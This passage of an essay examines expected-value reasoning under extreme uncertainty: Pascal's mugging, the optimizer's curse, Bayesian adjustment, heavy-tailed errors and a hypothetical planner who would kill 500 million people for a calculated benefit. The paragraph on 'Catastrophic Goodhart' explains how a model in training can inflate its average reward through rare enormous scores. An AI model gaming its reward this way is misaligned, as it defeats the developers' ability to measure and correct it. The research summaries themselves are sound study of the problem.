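Nordhaus's arguments about temperature are stronger. Weitzman averaged the upper limits of separate studies instead of combining their evidence, which exaggerates the uncertainty. Nordhaus also used ice cores covering 400,000 years to estimate that doubling carbon dioxide can't warm the planet by more than about 12°C. He took this to rule out the infinite expectation. Weitzman had already argued that a limit on warming doesn't limit the damage, since nobody knows what warming of that size would do to consumption.

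Finally, the theorem concerns the expected state of the world and doesn't involve any policy. Nordhaus points out that if nothing could prevent the very worst asteroid impacts, their probability would make no difference to what people should do. For the same reason, far-fetched outcomes cancel out of a comparison when an act doesn't change their probabilities.

### How much depends on the cap

Weitzman's own remedy was to put a cap on the loss, by assuming that consumption can't fall below some minimum. Suppose people have ten observations of the logarithm of consumption, with a mean of 0 and an estimated standard deviation of 1. With a standard prior, the expected loss depends on the cap like this:

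| Largest possible loss | Expected loss if s is known to be 1 | Expected loss if s is estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.65 | 2.0 |
| 1 million | 1.65 | 2.2 |
| 1 billion | 1.65 | 3.7 |
| 1 trillion | 1.65 | about 75 |
| no limit | 1.65 | infinite |

In this example the cap hardly matters until it is enormous. For any fixed cap, more observations also bring the expected loss closer to its true value. Weitzman accepts this but adds that for any fixed number of observations, a large enough cap makes the expected loss as large as you like.

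The cap matters much more when a catastrophe isn't so improbable. Weitzman sets it with a number λ that works like the value economists put on a human life. If λ is 100, people would accept an extra one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe in return for 1% more consumption. With the utility function used here, minimum consumption is 1/(1 + λ) of today's level. To avoid a catastrophe of probability q altogether, people should be willing to give up a share of consumption equal to

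λq/(1 + λq).

For a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, this gives:

| λ | Minimum consumption, as a share of today's | Share of consumption worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

Weitzman considers 100 a reasonable figure for an individual life, but thinks the figure for civilisation, or for all life on Earth, is presumably much higher. Like c in the bounded utility functions discussed earlier, λ measures the limit on utility against an ordinary good, in this case consumption over one period of the model, such as a year. Better climate data could reduce the uncertainty about q, but λ is a judgement about how bad a catastrophe would be. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas behind his approach than to its technical details.

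## Whether to act on an enormous calculated benefit

J_Thomas2's imagined planner killed 500 million people because it calculated that doing so was better, but it had no way to tell how accurate its calculations were. Even if every step of the arithmetic was right, it is unclear how much weight a calculated benefit deserves when it is enormous and its error is unknown. Charities and governments face milder versions of this problem whenever a rough estimate ranks a project that will probably fail above one that is well tested.

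### The optimizer's curse

Suppose three options are all worth 0, and you estimate each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. If you choose the option with the highest estimate, you should expect it to fall short of that estimate by 0.85 on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

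Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment but don't remove it. If neighbouring true values are 1 apart, you choose the best option 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

The effect grows with the number of options. If the errors are normally distributed, the largest error among a thousand worthless options averages 3.2 standard deviations, and the largest among a million averages 4.9. If the errors have the same standard deviation but a heavy tail, in which the chance of an error above N falls as N⁻³, the averages rise to about 14 and 155 standard deviations. Someone who searches through many speculative schemes for an enormous benefit is therefore likely to choose one whose benefit has been greatly overestimated.

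A model can be accurate on average and still mislead someone who uses it to choose the best option. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which the model is badly wrong only where data are sparse. The option that looks best lies in that region. The model predicts a result close to the best that any option could achieve, but the actual result is zero.

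Retesting the chosen option on new data removes the bias that comes from picking the highest score. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied AI systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scores best on a small test. The final score overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 questions not used for selection removed the average bias in the measured improvement, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. But nobody can run such a test on a scheme that might affect trillions of people in the far future.

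### Karnofsky's correction

Even without a new test, you can adjust an estimate using what you knew beforehand. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He compared a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. A beer-rating site he describes handles such cases by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. By that formula, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

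Estimates of how much good an action does have no number of reviews, so Karnofsky used the size of the likely error instead. Suppose the values of actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. If an estimate X has a normal error with standard deviation e, then by Bayes' rule the action's expected value is

X × s²/(s² + e²).

Let s be 1. An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 is then worth 5, and an estimate of 10 with an error of 10 is worth about 0.1. Karnofsky assumed that the error in a claim like the mugger's is as large as the claim itself, which gives a corrected value of

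X/(1 + X²).

A claim of 1 is worth 0.5, but a claim of 1,000 is worth only about 0.001, so the mugger does worse by promising more. Someone who instead assumes a 99.99% chance that the claim is baseless values a claim of X at 0.0001 × X, which the mugger can make as large as he likes by raising X.

If the prior and the size of the error are right, the correction also removes the optimizer's curse. The corrected value is then the average true value of all actions with that estimate, so the action with the highest corrected value will, on average, be as good as that value.

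### When true values have a heavy tail

The online essay *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* objects that Karnofsky's prior almost rules out enormous benefits before anyone looks for them. Under a standard normal distribution, the probability density at 10 is about 10⁻²² times the density at 0. Yet some actions seem to be worth far more than most. By the essay's rough calculation, a search for dangerous asteroids that cost about $100 million was worth about 10,000 lives in expectation, plus a millionth of the value of humanity's future. The essay adds that an expert's estimate may already account for the rarity of great successes, in which case adjusting for it again would count it twice.

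The table keeps the error the same throughout to make the effect of the prior easier to see. It assumes estimates are typically too high or too low by a factor of about 3.

| Distribution of true values | Corrected value of a claim of 1,000 | Corrected value of a claim of a million |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Log-normal, with median 1 and a typical spread of a factor of 3 | 44 | 1,400 |
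| Chance of a value above N falls as N⁻¹·¹ | 450 | 450,000 |

In the last row, the correction divides every large claim by about 2.2. A mugger can cancel it by promising 2.2 times as much.

Karnofsky's own example holds up better under a heavy-tailed prior than the table suggests, because it involves a different kind of error. In the table, an ordinary action almost never receives an estimate of 1,000. In his example, the error is as large as the claim, so a worthless action could easily receive any estimate, and the estimate carries almost no information. As the claim grows, its corrected value returns to the prior's average, unless the prior has no finite average, which is the original problem.

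Karnofsky (2014) developed the point about information in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*. He imagines consulting several models of a decision and giving less weight to those he is less sure of. He would pay $1 for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, but would refuse to pay a stranger who claimed to offer it. This matches how most people would react to the mugger. But Karnofsky worked with medians, because very fat-tailed distributions gave unrealistically high means. Expected utility is a mean, and rare, enormous values can raise a mean without changing the median.

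A correction can also raise an estimate. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) describes a case in which half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest, half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and Pascal can't tell them apart. Whichever he guesses, the average chance is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. A mugger asks for Pascal's guess and then promises enough happy days to make the deal worth 1.5 times the price if the guess is right. If Pascal guesses the higher chance, the deal is worth only 0.75 times the price, and he should plan to refuse. If he guesses the lower chance, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much, which makes the deal worth about 7,500 times the price, so Pascal should accept offers from the muggers who look least honest. Allowing for mistakes changes how large an offer has to be, but with unbounded utilities some offers are still large enough to accept.

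### When errors have a heavy tail

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models a score as an option's true value plus an independent error, and examines how the average true value of accepted options changes as the minimum score for acceptance rises. If the error has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, this average also rises without limit. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than that of true value, the average falls back to what it would be without any selection.

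Suppose true values have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the errors do too, options that score above 100 have an average true value of about 50, since value and error contribute equally to the score. If the chance of an error above N instead falls as N⁻², options that score above 100 have an average true value of about 0.02, and options that score above 1,000 about 0.002, because nearly every high score comes from an enormous error. As with Karnofsky's correction, higher scores then go with lower average true values.

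The result depends on the error being independent of the true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes cases in which over-optimising a measure is useless from cases in which it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and gives an example of harm. In one version of the example, true values average 1 and large errors tend to occur with low true values. Among options that score above 100, the average true value is about 0.0001.

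Kwa and his co-authors were mainly interested in AI training, where developers reward a model for a high score and penalise it for departing from its earlier behaviour. They proved that the usual penalty fails when scores are heavy-tailed, because a model can raise its average score without limit by getting an enormous score very rarely. The scoring systems they tested appeared to have light tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a penalty with more weight on rare, extreme changes limits the score. This result covers tails somewhat heavier than exponential, but not tails that fall only as a power of N.

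Whether to believe an enormous estimate therefore depends on whether true values or errors have the heavier tail. In speculative calculations the errors probably do, because multiplying several guesses can give a result that is wrong by many orders of magnitude. One mistaken assumption about the far future can add thirty zeros to the result.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that a very small calculated probability is often less important than the probability of a flaw in the calculation. Suppose scientists calculate that an experiment has a 10⁻⁹ chance of causing a disaster. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, and if it is, the chance of disaster is 10⁻⁴. The overall risk is then

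(0.999 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.001 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 10⁻⁷,

which is a hundred times the calculated figure. Reducing the calculated risk to 10⁻¹² would hardly change the total. Only checking the argument, or finding independent evidence of safety, would help much. The answer does depend on the 10⁻⁴, which is itself a guess. If a flawed argument meant a risk of only 10⁻⁸, the total would be almost the same as the calculated figure.

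The same reasoning can produce enormous calculated benefits. Someone may be too unsure of their models to give any claim a probability below one in a million. If they are told that a donation will save 10⁵⁰ lives, they must then calculate that it saves at least 10⁴⁴ lives in expectation. Karnofsky objects that this turns confusion into near certainty that the donation is overwhelmingly valuable. A minimum probability also can't apply to every claim, since the probabilities of more than a million mutually incompatible claims would then add up to more than 1.

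Model error also affects the planner's estimate of the harm. Killing 500 million people could cause a war or the collapse of a civilisation, and a calculation that leaves this out understates the risk, just as the scientists' calculation does.

### Double or nothing

A gamble can be a bad idea even when nobody doubts the probabilities. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen described a game to Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX at the time. With a 51% chance, a second Earth appears somewhere else, and with a 49% chance, everything disappears. Cowen asked whether he would play, and keep playing double or nothing. According to Marginal Revolution's *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024), Bankman-Fried first said that the new Earth might be less valuable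 if people would have settled that planet anyway, and that one could question whether the offer was real. Cowen told him to ignore the first caveat, and Bankman-Fried set the second aside himself.

Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 2 × 0.51 = 1.02.

| Rounds | Expected number of Earths | Chance that anything is left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% |
| 5 | 1.10 | 3.5% |
| 20 | 1.49 | 1 in 700,000 |
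| 100 | 7.2 | about 1 in 2 × 10²⁹ |

After 20 rounds, the expected number of Earths is up by about 49%, but all of it comes from a tiny chance of having about a million. Cowen suggested that this strategy leads to nonexistence. Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to an enormously valuable existence, which is possible after any fixed number of rounds. But if each Earth is worth as much as the last, every further round raises expected utility, so an agent that maximises it never chooses to stop, and the chance that anything survives endless play is zero.

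Bounding utility limits how long the agent plays, but the agent may still accept a high chance of losing everything. Suppose the utility of x Earths is 1 − exp(−x/c). The agent plays as long as it has fewer than about c/25 Earths, so it refuses the first round only if c is below about 25. If c is 1,000, it plays six rounds, with a 98% chance of losing everything. An agent that ignores probabilities below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 would agree to 13 rounds if it considered all the rounds together, but would never stop if it considered each round separately.

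Ole Peters, the physicist who reinterpreted Bernoulli's logarithm, argues that the right measure is the long-run growth rate, which is the average change per round in the logarithm of your wealth. A bet that can leave you with nothing has a growth rate of minus infinity, so this measure rules out Cowen's game. If you could bet only part of your wealth at the same odds, it would grow fastest if you staked 2% of it each round. Staking more than about 4% would eventually ruin you, even though every bet had a positive expectation.

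This is good advice for someone who reinvests everything in a long series of bets. It is harder to apply to a single decision or to benefits that add up instead of multiplying. The growth rate is also mathematically the same as logarithmic utility, so Menger's faster-growing prizes make it infinite. Since any chance of total loss outweighs every finite gain, someone who thinks every option carries such a chance can't use the measure to choose between them.

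### Accepting a likely loss

Joe Carlsmith's *On expected utility, part 2* defends some gambles that will probably fail. It gives three arguments for choosing a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives over saving one life for certain.

The first breaks the gamble into coin tosses. Suppose you think an even chance of saving twice as many people is as good as saving the smaller number for certain. Then, over seven tosses, saving one life for certain is as good as a 0.8% chance of saving 128. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 is better than that, because both the chance and the number of lives saved are higher.

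In the second argument, you draw one of 100 numbered balls from an urn, and the 1,000 people are saved if you draw ball 1. Saving Bob, one of the 1,000, has the same value whether he is saved on a draw of ball 1 or ball 2, because the two are equally likely. If you reassign the people one at a time until each ball would save ten of them, you save ten people for certain, which is clearly better than saving one.

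Third, suppose 1,000 people are drowning and the safe option saves one of them at random. Each person has a 0.1% chance of survival under the safe option and a 1% chance under the gamble, so they would all want you to gamble.

These arguments seem strong in this case. A single rescue team would probably lose the gamble, but if 1,000 teams independently took it, they would have a more than 99.9% chance of saving at least 2,000 people in total. If they all chose the safe option, they would save 1,000.

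Carlsmith warns that real probabilities are rarely so clear, and that with unbounded utility the coin-toss argument leads to fanaticism. This is one reason he is interested in bounded utility functions. A commenter added that in a real emergency, the evidence that a rescue is certain is probably much better than the evidence for a 1% chance of success.

The third argument doesn't support Cowen's game. The second Earth would contain other people, so everyone now alive would face a 49% chance of death with nothing to gain. The argument doesn't support the planner either, because the 500 million victims would die to benefit someone else. The benefit might still justify their deaths, but the planner can't say that the victims would have chosen the plan for their own sake.

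### What each response advises the planner

Suppose the killing would have a probability p of producing some enormous benefit. The advice then depends on how the planner handles unlimited value.

| Response | Advice |
|---|---|
| Bound the utility function | Refuse unless p is above 28% if c is 10⁹ lives, 0.5% if c is 10¹¹, or 1 in 2 million if c is 10¹⁵ |
| Restrict the probabilities with the leverage penalty | Refuse unless the evidence is at least 5 million times as likely if the benefit is real |
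| Use stochastic dominance alone | Either choice is permissible unless p is above about 0.5%, if uncertainty about background value has a scale of 10¹¹ lives |
| Ignore tiny probabilities | Refuse if p is below the threshold, and kill if p is above it and the benefit is large enough |
| Accept fanaticism | Kill, however small p is, if the benefit is large enough and no comparable harm offsets it |

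The first row assumes that losses have the same exponential form as gains. With c at 10¹¹, the deaths have a utility of about −0.005, and no benefit can have a utility above 1. The planner can then put an error bound on the calculation, as J_Thomas2 wanted, because omitted possibilities can outweigh the deaths only if their combined probability is at least about 0.5%. A planner who had examined possibilities with a combined probability above 99.5% and found no benefit could safely refuse, though few calculations about the far future are likely to be that complete.

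The second row follows from the 100/N limit on the chance of being able to affect N people. Before any evidence, the expected benefit is at most 100 lives, so the evidence has to multiply it by at least 5 million to match the deaths. Evidence that strong is common in ordinary life, but it has to distinguish a world with the benefit from one without it, and a calculation alone rarely does that.

The finer rules that compare options by their difference may give no usable answer here, because killing 500 million people would surely change the probabilities of some far-fetched outcomes. Fanatics have the same difficulty, as Tarleton suggested in a 2008 reply, because the killing may also cause an enormous harm.

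Karnofsky's correction offers a simpler reason to refuse. If the planner cannot tell how correct the calculations are, they provide almost no information about the benefit. The planner should then rely on what people already knew, which is that the act kills 500 million people and that killings on this scale have no record of great hidden benefits. For someone with unbounded utilities, this seems the best reason available, though it works only if the prior has a finite average.

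### Irreversibility, waiting and limits on harm

Killing is irreversible, while a planner who refuses to kill can usually reconsider. But refusing can be irreversible too, for example if an asteroid is about to hit. Irreversibility matters mainly because it prevents the planner from using anything learned later, so its importance depends on what there is to learn and how much harm a delay would do.

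Suppose killing 500 million people has a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10¹⁵ lives. The expected benefit is a billion lives, twice the number of deaths. If an investigation could establish whether the benefit is real, the planner could wait for the result and kill only if it is, which would avoid nearly all of the expected deaths. Waiting is better unless the delay has at least about a 50% chance of losing the opportunity.

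That is a strong argument for waiting, but a larger promised benefit weakens it. When the possible benefit is 10²⁰ lives, the planner should act immediately if the delay has even a 1 in 200,000 chance of losing the opportunity. An agent with unbounded utilities can therefore be talked out of waiting, just as it can be talked into the killing. With a bounded utility function, increasing the promised benefit eventually stops making a difference.

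GiveWell's post recommends demanding more evidence for more drastic actions, and giving more weight to a conclusion if several unrelated lines of argument support it. The second rule helps because independent errors partly cancel. But if ten calculations all assume the same far-future population, an error in that assumption can make them all wrong by the same factor.

A moral limit on harm, by contrast, doesn't depend on the accuracy of the calculation. If killing innocent people is wrong even when it would produce more good, the planner must refuse regardless of p or the size of the benefit. But many people who accept such a limit would let a large enough benefit override it, and an enormous calculated benefit would exceed any finite level they set. An absolute limit needs a rule about risk, since even driving to work has some chance of killing someone. Forbidding every such risk would forbid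 almost everything, and permitting small risks requires a threshold, which has the same problems as other thresholds.

An absolute limit could still forbid the certain killing of 500 million people, and that may be reason enough to refuse. But such a limit doesn't help Pascal decide whether to hand over his wallet, or a donor choose between bed nets and a tiny chance of saving 10⁵⁰ lives, because neither would be killing anyone.
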